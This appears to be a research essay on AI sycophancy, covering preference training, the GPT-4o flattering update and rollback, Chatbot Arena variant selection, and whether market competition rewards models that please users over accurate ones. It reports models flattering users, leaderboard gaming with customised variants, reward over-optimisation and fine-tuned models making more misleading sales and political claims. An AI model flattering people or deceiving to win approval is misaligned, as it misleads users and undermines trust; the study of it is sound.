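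Even a weak preference can add up over many rounds. In HH-RLHF, when two answers differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. If users chose praising answers over plain ones at that rate, and the developer retrained only on the chosen answers, the share of praising answers in the two-answer example would rise from 20% to 58% in ten rounds. At the Community Alignment rate of about 52%, it would reach only 29%. Real training mixes in other data, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

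If preference training were the main source of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic during it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text, then learns to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning, and finally trains on preferences. The table gives sycophancy scores, in per cent, before and after preference training.

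| Type of sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points. Every model already had at least 92% as much sycophancy before that stage as it had afterwards. The largest late increase was 11.7 points in how often OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions. It came from a further training stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

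Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. In each model, they found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers, then measured how strongly different data produced it. On average, the example answers and the preference data produced it about equally. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many training examples during supervised fine-tuning as during preference training, and the four most sycophantic datasets for each model were all sets of example answers. The preference data did push toward sycophancy, as expected, since preferred answers showed more of the pattern than rejected ones in all three models.

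These results are evidence against the idea that a single stage of preference training makes an honest model sycophantic. They are weaker evidence about a product that a company repeatedly updates in response to its users, such as GPT-4o, because each model went through preference training only once. The models were also small.

Many of the example answers were written by larger AI models that had already been through preference training. Some of the sycophancy that seems to come from supervised fine-tuning may therefore have begun with the raters' choices used to train those larger models. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace this, because the larger models' developers haven't published their training data. As a partial check, they scored a collection of human preferences and found less of the sycophantic pattern there than in either kind of training data. But this doesn't show what the larger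 models had learned before they wrote the examples.

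## What does choosing among checkpoints and releases select for?

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after putting it into ChatGPT. The update that reached users in late April 2025 is probably the best-documented case of a developer releasing a more sycophantic model because its scores looked good. OpenAI's account is detailed enough to separate the effects of training from those of the release decision.

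### The GPT-4o update, step by step

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to its training process separately, then combines the promising ones into one candidate. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and newer data. Each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

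Testing each change separately can miss a problem like this even if every test is accurate. Suppose each of three changes adds two points of flattery, and flattery starts to mislead people at five points. Each change passes its own test, but a model with all three has six points.

One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the clicks are useful, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

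This can happen without either signal changing. Suppose flattery costs an answer 2 points on the main signal and earns it 3 points on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has a fifth of the weight, flattery loses a point overall (0.8 × −2 + 0.2 × 3 = −1), so training discourages it. If the thumbs signal's weight rises to half, flattery gains half a point, and training starts to reinforce it.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this reward model was too easy to over-optimise. He also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer. Thumbs clicks always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

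The candidate then did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. None of the pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the expert testers who chat with each candidate felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI gave the evaluation and A/B test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the candidate.

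The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### What training did and what the release decision did

Training made the candidate sycophantic, and OpenAI then released it to users. If OpenAI had rejected the candidate, the thumbs reward would still have produced a flattering model, but only testers and a small group of users would have used it. Without the thumbs reward, the A/B test might still have favoured flattery, but the candidate would probably have been less flattering.

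The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both relied on the same kind of evaluator. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks were part of the training reward and also among the results OpenAI looked at in the test. The expert testers' judgments came closest to an independent measure, but OpenAI gave them less weight.

The flattery may have built up over more than one update. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. OpenAI's account includes no sycophancy scores for the earlier updates, so it's hard to tell whether the flattery increased gradually or in a single jump.

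Lambert reports that some well-respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made the change on purpose and reversed it only because of the reaction. He thinks it was an error in training and evaluation, and says that the people who train model behaviour at the leading companies aren't trying to increase engagement. OpenAI's account doesn't require the model to have intended anything either, since a tendency to agree, a reward that favoured it and a test that missed it are enough to explain what happened.

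### Did the users' standards change?

The GPT-4o case is evidence that selection can widen the gap when the evaluator stays the same. In OpenAI's explanation, users already preferred agreeable answers and the new reward gave that preference more influence, so the case isn't evidence that the evaluator got worse.

OpenAI has reported no test that could reveal an evaluator shift, such as having people rate the same saved answers before and after using the new version. The public reaction gives little sign that users had become more lenient. Many complained within days, though they may not be the same people who had clicked thumbs-up.

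OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should help if people tire of flattery. But if they become attached to a flattering model, as some GPT-4o users later did, the model will still score well on long-term satisfaction. Scoring models later also gives any change in the users time to affect the score, which is one of the conditions under which selection can favour a model for changing its evaluator.

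### Did the correction last?

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch.

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, was much less sycophantic by the company's own measure. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

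OpenAI trained GPT-5 against a sycophancy score, so a good result on a similar score could overstate how much less sycophantic the model has become. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a forum post, argues that such training may eventually teach models to flatter in ways that people don't notice, though it accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement for now.

Tests from outside OpenAI also show improvement, but much sycophancy remains. In *PersistBench* (2026), which tests models that have long-term memories about a user, GPT-4o failed 69.5% of the sycophancy cases on the first attempt and GPT-5.2 failed 36.0%. Given three attempts at each case, GPT-4o failed at least once in 88.0% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 59.0%. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT pushed back more with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. Its results for GPT-5 through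 the developer interface were the reverse of those from a similar test two months earlier, so a single test of a release may be a poor guide to how the model behaves later.

If choosing releases by user approval steadily favoured flattery and nothing opposed it, newer models should be more sycophantic across the industry. The available measurements don't show this:

- Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend toward more sycophancy over time.
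- *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models. Average sycophancy rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell back to 1.48 in 3.0.
- Anthropic's automated audits, as *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports, gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, and its successor Opus 5.5 an average of 1.60.

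These results could mean that the pressure toward flattery is weak, or that developers are counteracting it. The second is likely true to some extent, since OpenAI and Anthropic both now measure sycophancy in their models. Sycophancy still isn't negligible, though. The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment was about as sycophantic as the average model on the market, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported what the user was already inclined to do.

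The quick rollback is good evidence that developers can correct their mistakes. OpenAI still had the earlier version, so it could replace the flattering one within days. But the problem was large and sudden enough for the public to notice. If ten successive updates had each made the model slightly more flattering, perhaps none would have caused complaints, and restoring the previous version would have undone only the last of them.

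### Publishing the best of many variants

Public rankings give developers another way to choose among versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* draws on about two million Chatbot Arena votes covering 243 models. Between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models, the researchers found 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google on the main site. Meta had 43 counting the site's separate ranking for image tasks. The companies could see each variant's score and publish only the one they chose.

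The practice was common. *Celebrating Community Impact*, from the company that ran LMArena, reports more than 400 public models and more than 300 tests of unreleased ones.

A variant's score depends partly on luck, because each one gets different voters, prompts and opponents. To see how much luck matters, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

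In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. It also rejected the paper's simulation of how much a company could gain by testing several variants. The paper gives inconsistent figures for that simulation, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. The gain depends on the spread of the variants' scores, which LMArena said the researchers had picked arbitrarily. By LMArena's own analysis, a company that tested 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain would shrink toward zero as new votes came in.

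LMArena's figure seems reasonable for luck alone. With 3,000 votes, the standard deviation of a score due to chance is roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 identical copies would score about 2.25 standard deviations, or 14 points, above average. Luck matters more when there are fewer votes. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. At that precision, the best of 27 identical copies would score around 21 points above average. An undeserved 21-point lead between two equal models would raise the expected share of wins from 50% to 53%, but it can be worth several places in a crowded ranking.

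New votes correct for luck, but not for qualities that voters consistently overrate. Before the release of Llama 4, Meta submitted an experimental version to LMArena, where it ranked second. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the LMArena version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. More votes would probably have confirmed the experimental version's high score, because voters liked its answers.

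The two sides disagree about whether that is a problem. LMArena said in a statement reported by The Decoder that when testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". This is right if the votes reflect how good the responses are, but if voters give too much credit for an expressive style, testing more variants will select for more of that style.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found some evidence that models can improve at pleasing Arena voters without improving much elsewhere. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objected that an AI judges ArenaHard, so the result may not hold for human votes.

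The paper recommended that the site publish every score permanently and limit how many variants a company can test at once, suggesting a limit of three. The site's rules as of April 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, include neither measure. Companies can still test several variants and see the results in private. If a company releases a variant it has tested, the site marks the variant's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that launches a model early on the site must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. These rules address lucky scores and swapped models, but not biases that voters share.

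### How much can one choice select for?

The main objection to treating release decisions as important is that they are few compared with the thousands of updates in a training run.

We can compare the two in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Four such answers can identify one of 16 candidates, because 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, so picking one of 16 carries at most four bits. However much information the evaluator has about the candidates, only its choice affects the next models. Four such choices a year for ten years would carry at most 160 bits in total.

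A training run can use far more information. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model to make up to 300,000 comparisons between answers, then trained smaller reward models on the results. Each comparison provides at most one bit of information.

Another measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, describes how far selection moves a distribution. In best-of-16 sampling, for example, a model writes 16 answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. To calculate the divergence, researchers divide each answer's probability after selection by its probability before, take the logarithm, and average the result over the selected answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

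To calculate it, let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score below a given answer. Before selection, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. When the best of n answers wins, an answer at position u becomes n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. With 16 answers, one at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, while one in the middle becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The average logarithm works out as:

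KL divergence = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

For 16 answers, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (2.65 bits). If selection always produced an answer from the top sixteenth, the divergence would be four bits. The actual figure is lower because the highest-scoring of the 16 is sometimes a fairly ordinary answer.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula gives an upper limit. The true divergence is lower when a model often gives the same answer. For example, if a model gives each of two answers half the time, the divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats, however many samples it writes.

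According to Aouad and colleagues, if true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a divergence of K nats can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K). For 1.84 nats, the limit is 1.92 standard deviations. Choosing the best of 16 raises average quality by 1.77 standard deviations when the evaluator makes no mistakes.

| Candidates | Bits, at most | KL divergence in nats, at most | Winner's average lead in score, in standard deviations |
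|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 27 | 4.8 | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.91 | 3.24 |

The limit grows with the square root of the divergence, so choosing from more candidates soon adds little. Doubling the limit for 16 candidates would take four times the divergence, which means choosing from about 4,200 candidates.

Picking one of 16 checkpoints is also weaker selection than best-of-16 sampling, because the developer makes a single choice for all prompts. Sampling involves a new choice for each prompt, so it can select different qualities in a maths answer and in a letter of condolence.

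However, divergence is an imperfect basis for comparing selection with training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that divergence keeps growing throughout reinforcement learning, but that each nat of divergence brings less improvement, and less over-optimisation, than it does in best-of-n sampling. Counting nats therefore makes training look somewhat more powerful than it is.

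Aouad and colleagues also show that the gain in true quality has a second limit, which depends on the amount of comparison data. Once training reaches that limit, further training against the same reward model can't improve true quality, though the score may keep rising. Much of the proxy gap could therefore arise in training, before a developer compares any checkpoints.

### Weak selection on neutral traits

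A developer's choices can select between behaviours that training has already produced, even though, as the objection shows, they can't build a complicated behaviour from nothing. If half the candidate models open their answers with praise and the training reward doesn't depend on it, a single bit of information from the developer's choice is enough to determine whether the next model does so.

Small effects can also add up. Suppose the tendency to praise correlates at 0.3 with the score that decides releases, and so accounts for only 9% of the variation in that score. Choosing the best of 16 then raises praise by 0.3 × 1.77, or about 0.53 standard deviations. If successors fully inherit the tendency and each new set of candidates varies as much as the last, praise rises by 5.3 standard deviations in ten rounds. But if training removes half of the accumulated increase each round, the increase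 levels off at about 1.1 standard deviations.

This reply applies only to traits that training doesn't affect, and training on user ratings affects how much a model praises users. In the GPT-4o update, the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably increased flattery more than the choice of candidate did. Release decisions matter more when developers don't train on user ratings.

Developers choose training recipes as well as finished models. The decision whether to include a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings carries at most one bit of information, but it affects every later update in the training run. The number of bits in a choice therefore doesn't measure how large its consequences are.

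The same is true of training data. Yang and colleagues argue that developers' decisions about data may contribute more to sycophancy than users' preferences do. A developer who keeps a set of example answers because it improves maths scores also keeps any flattery in those answers, and so does everyone who copies the training recipe. A single choice can also reduce sycophancy on the same scale. OpenAI's decision to add a sycophancy score to GPT-5's reward seems to have done so.

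## Does market competition favour models that please their users over better ones?

A developer can stop training on user ratings, test for sycophancy and reject a flattering checkpoint, yet still lose customers to a rival whose assistant agrees with them more. If enough customers leave, the rival earns more and can build more successors, so flattery spreads through the market despite the first developer's precautions. Competition could also work against flattery, because people who act on bad advice may notice that it was bad and drop the assistant that gave it.

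Economists have argued for decades about what competition selects for. Much depends on whether buyers can find out how good their purchase was.

### Firms that survive without knowing why

Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that economists can predict which kinds of firm will last without assuming that anyone runs them well. Only profitable firms survive, whatever their owners intended.

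Alchian illustrates this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still moving. They look as if they planned well, but they were lucky. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of travel changes, although no traveller has changed course.

AI companies need revenue to keep going. Suppose one company's assistant happens to praise its users, and praised users renew their subscriptions more often. The company will grow even if nobody there planned or noticed the praise.

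To survive in a market, a company only has to beat its actual competitors. Alchian compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. If every AI assistant on sale flatters its users, competition can only determine which of those assistants survive.

Alchian also warns against treating success as proof of skill. He borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins until the player who lost the first toss draws level. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, by chance alone. Similarly, a flattering assistant's popularity alone doesn't show that flattery made it popular.

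The economist Sidney Winter objected that if a firm succeeds without knowing why, other firms can't learn what to copy. This inheritance problem is less serious for AI models, because a developer can build on a popular model without knowing which of its behaviours people liked.

### When do markets reward accuracy?

Alchian's surviving firms are profitable, but their products aren't necessarily good. Later economists asked whether financial markets select for investors with accurate beliefs, a case where "good" is easier to define. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys the results.

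Suppose Ana and Ben repeatedly bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Ana believes the chance is 60% and Ben believes it is 50%. Before each toss, they both divide all their money between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs, and the winning bets share the pot. Each head multiplies Ana's wealth relative to Ben's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. After 100 tosses with 60 heads:

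Ana's wealth / Ben's wealth = 1.2^60 × 0.8^40 ≈ 7.5

If they started with equal amounts, Ana now has about 88% of the money. After 1,000 tosses at the same rate, Ben has almost nothing.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove a much more general result. In a complete market, where people can trade on every possible outcome, investors with accurate beliefs end up with the wealth if everyone is equally patient. Patience matters because an investor who saves more can outlast one with better beliefs.

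The result can fail in incomplete markets. Suppose some investors are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Investors with accurate beliefs may sensibly respond by spending more now and saving less. Their share of total wealth then shrinks, and they can eventually disappear from the market while the optimists survive.

Selection among firms is also less reliable than Alchian's followers hoped. Blume and Easley's survey describes work by Dutta and Radner on firms that pay their owners as much as possible on average. These firms keep only limited reserves, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts them. Efficient firms can lose out too, because prices, and therefore profits, depend on which other firms are in the market.

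Ana gets rich because the coin settles every bet, whatever the two of them think. An AI assistant's income usually depends on its users' opinions. If users find out when an answer was wrong and take their money elsewhere, their opinions reward accuracy somewhat as the coin does. If they never find out, the income doesn't depend on whether the answer was right, so there is no reason to expect the market to favour accuracy.

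### Why rivals may leave a mistake alone

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) showed why a company may not profit from trying to win a rival's customers by pointing out a mistake those customers are making.

Their example is a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to provide. Guests don't think about extras such as parking and phone calls when they book, but end up spending $20 on them. For simplicity, the extras cost Hilton nothing. Competition then pushes the advertised price down to $80, because Hilton makes up the other $20 on the extras.

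A rival called Transparent charges $100, includes the extras for free, and advertises the truth about Hilton's prices. A guest who learns about them can still book at Hilton for $80 and avoid the extras, for instance by bringing a mobile phone and taking taxis. If the inconvenience is equivalent to paying $10, the stay costs the guest $90, so they have no reason to switch to Transparent. The advertising reduces Hilton's income and helps its guests, but Transparent gains nothing.

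Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. It occurs only if enough customers are unaware of the extras and informed customers can easily avoid them. They think it helps explain why printer makers advertise cheap printers but keep quiet about the ink, which can cost ten times as much as the printer over its life. In a survey they cite, only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer.

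Something similar could happen with flattery. Suppose a company warns the public that a rival's assistant flatters its users. People who take the warning seriously could keep using the rival's assistant and ask it to be more critical, in which case the company would have paid to improve its rival's product.

But the comparison is loose, because informed guests stay at Hilton for a room that unaware guests subsidise, and flattery doesn't obviously give informed users a similar benefit. They have less reason to stay, so a more honest competitor might win them over. Some users may know they're being flattered and like it anyway, and then better information won't change what they choose.

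The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller make a broader claim in their book *Phishing for Phools*. According to passages quoted on the World Bank's blog, they argue that if people have any weakness in knowing what they really want, and someone can profit from it, markets will take advantage. A review on Econlib quotes their line that the free market "exploits our weaknesses automatically". They give the example of the cinnamon-roll chain Cinnabon, and write that if it hadn't thought of its product, someone else would have had a similar idea sooner or later. As in Alchian's argument, competition rewards the firms that happen to do what is profitable, which here means exploiting human weakness.

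The reviewer thinks Akerlof and Shiller make the problem sound pervasive and unavoidable. It reminds him of the spam emails of the 1990s, which annoyed most people but presumably found enough buyers to pay for themselves. Spam also gives some reason for optimism, because filters eventually became effective against it. Companies can sell protection from a weakness as well as exploit it, at least when people know they want protection.

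### What can users check?

Reputation and repeat purchases discourage exploitation more for some products than for others. Economists call wine an experience good because buyers learn how good it is by drinking it. They call car repair a credence good because the driver can tell whether the car runs afterwards, but not whether it needed a new gearbox.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested both kinds of pressure in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Each buyer needed either a minor or a major treatment, but only the seller knew which. In some versions of the market, the seller could supply the minor treatment when the buyer needed the major one. The researchers varied whether buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, whether they could choose among several sellers, and whether the rules required sellers to solve the buyer's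 problem.

That obligation made the most difference. Letting buyers recognise sellers had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without the obligation it didn't make the market more efficient, because sellers often supplied too little. But in earlier experiments on experience goods by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, which Dulleck and colleagues discuss, reputation improved the market and competition improved it further.

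How easily users can judge an AI assistant's answer depends on the question. If the assistant writes code that crashes, the user soon knows. If it tells someone that they were right in a quarrel, or that their business plan is sound, they may never learn whether this was true. Competition should therefore improve the quality of code more than the honesty of personal advice. An assistant that writes good code can also flatter its users, so people may choose it for its code and get the flattery with it.

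In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) simulated a market where users can check every answer. Ten simulated users asked competing language models factual questions, and their preference for a model changed depending only on whether its answers were correct. Six models competed in the first half of the simulation, and a seventh joined for the second half.

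The most accurate model, Qwen3, won the largest share of questions in both versions of the market. When it was in the market from the start, it received 51.6% of questions in the first half and 57.8% in the second. When it joined late, it still received 36.0%, more than any established rival.

Accuracy predicted the other models' shares less well. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 had nearly the same accuracy score, 27.7 and 27.6, but when DeepSeek joined late, it received 12.0% of the questions and Llama received 4.6%. Kim and colleagues conclude that a newcomer has trouble winning its due share of a concentrated market, but the evidence is weak. If shares were proportional to accuracy, DeepSeek would have received 13.2%, close to its actual share. Different models also joined the two markets, so the comparison can't separate the effect of concentration from differences between the newcomers.

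Competition can leave users worse off even when they judge quality perfectly. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) give an example in *Market Games for Generative Models* with two equally large groups of users and two platforms, each of which picks one model to offer. One platform offers a model worth 0.90 to the first group, the other offers a model worth 0.80 to the second, and average welfare is 0.85.

Then an all-round model becomes available. Suppose it is worth 0.91 to the first group and 0.77 to the second, which fits the totals in the paper. Either platform could adopt it and attract the first group, so both end up offering it. Average welfare falls to 0.84 because the second group has lost the model that suited it best. No evaluator made a mistake, and the proxy gap is zero throughout. A disappointing market outcome therefore doesn't by itself show that users chose badly.

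### Agents that never learn the rules

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a market where the competitors don't know what they are competing for. This makes them closer to Alchian's travellers than to Kim's users and Wei's platforms, which choose deliberately.

Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 each tried to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one result from the other. The copies, or agents, differed only in their system prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent by having Claude rewrite the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors "with variation". Each run lasted 25 rounds, and the researchers did ten runs for each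 set of rules.

One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) an agent wrote. Nobody told the agents about payments or bankruptcy, and they had no memory and got no feedback. The model that rewrote the prompts wasn't given the rules either.

With a 500-unit fine for each wrong answer, an agent breaks even if it is right 80% of the time. At the initial accuracy of 37%, it loses about 215 units a round and goes bankrupt in about five rounds. When tokens cost money, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer. Answers initially averaged 309 tokens, a length that also bankrupts an agent in about five rounds.

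| Rules | Accuracy, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy collapsed even though the rules didn't reward wrong answers. Claude makes more mistakes on hard arithmetic when it shows less of its working, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Accuracy and length correlated at 0.82 across all agents. By the end, prompts in this market included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

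The runs without payments are a control, because the researchers removed two random agents each round and replaced them with copies of random survivors. Accuracy still rose by 29 points. With only ten runs, the rise could be chance, or Claude may tend to make prompts more thorough when it rewrites them. If so, the rewriting could account for up to about half of the 57-point gain in the market with fines. The market that charged for tokens is better evidence of selection, because accuracy fell there even though it rose in the control.

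The experiment shows that competition can shape behaviour even when neither the agents nor the model that writes their prompts knows what earns payment. It is less informative about pleasing users, because payments were set by a fixed rule, which the agents couldn't flatter or change, rather than by a judge. The experiment is also a reminder that AI companies face pressure to cut computing costs as well as to please users. A company that saves money by shortening answers can make them worse if its customers don't check.

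### Competing for a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated a market where the judges were more like humans. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different backgrounds, who each chose the version they preferred.

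El and Zou trained the model on the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each audience member had thought of the two versions. They then had the trained model compete against the original on new material, and used GPT-4o to check both models' messages for misleading or harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of the time.

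| Task and model | Gain in win rate, in points | Messages with false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False or misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to be truthful. In one pitch, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Both models also used more populist language in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in posts.

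The increases sound larger in relative terms. The abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is the change from 1.7% to 4.8%. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. With the method that gained 6.3 points, misleading pitches rose 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41%.

Misleading claims in Qwen's sales pitches rose by about 40% with text feedback, yet the trained model won hardly more often than before. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that dishonesty made the models more successful. Perhaps fine-tuning made the pitches less accurate for some reason unrelated to what the audience liked. El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals, so their results can't separate the effect of picking winners from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

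The audience was artificial, but El and Zou also tested one case with real people and got a similar result. People who saw pairs of sales pitches preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

A larger limitation is that the simulated customers never received the product, so they could not find out that the silicone case was made of something else and go to another seller next time. The experiment therefore leaves out repeat purchases, the main way sellers in a market could lose business for making false claims. It also trained the models directly on the audience's choices, so it resembles a company optimising for sales more than a market in which firms grow or fail.

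### Do users want more flattery?

Competition will favour flattery only if users prefer it. In the experiments already mentioned from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues found that they do. The 1,604 participants considered conflicts between people, which in one experiment came from their own lives. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the answers higher, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. If customers behave like this, a company that makes its assistant more honest should expect to lose some.

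Conlon and Schwardmann found almost the opposite. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest some money, how much to give to a stranger or how much tax a household owes. They first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then talked to an ordinary chatbot for up to four minutes, for others to a more sycophantic one, and for the rest to no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot's prompt imitated products like ChatGPT. The sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

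On average, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% of the more sycophantic chatbot's. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less inclined to choose it for a later conversation, though the evidence for that is weak (p < 0.10).

The two experiments made different comparisons, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether people like sycophancy. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a deliberately anti-sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a somewhat sycophantic AI with a more sycophantic one. Both results make sense if people like a moderate amount of agreement and dislike much less or much more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to this "bliss point".

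Naveed and Fain's experiment fits the same pattern, and it covers both sides of the ordinary level.

| Experiment | Versions compared | Subject | What users preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Anti-sycophantic and sycophantic | Conflicts between people | Sycophantic |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective, ordinary and two levels of added sycophancy | Policy questions | Ordinary over objective, with no clear gain from added sycophancy |
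| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary and more sycophantic | Economic and social decisions | Ordinary |

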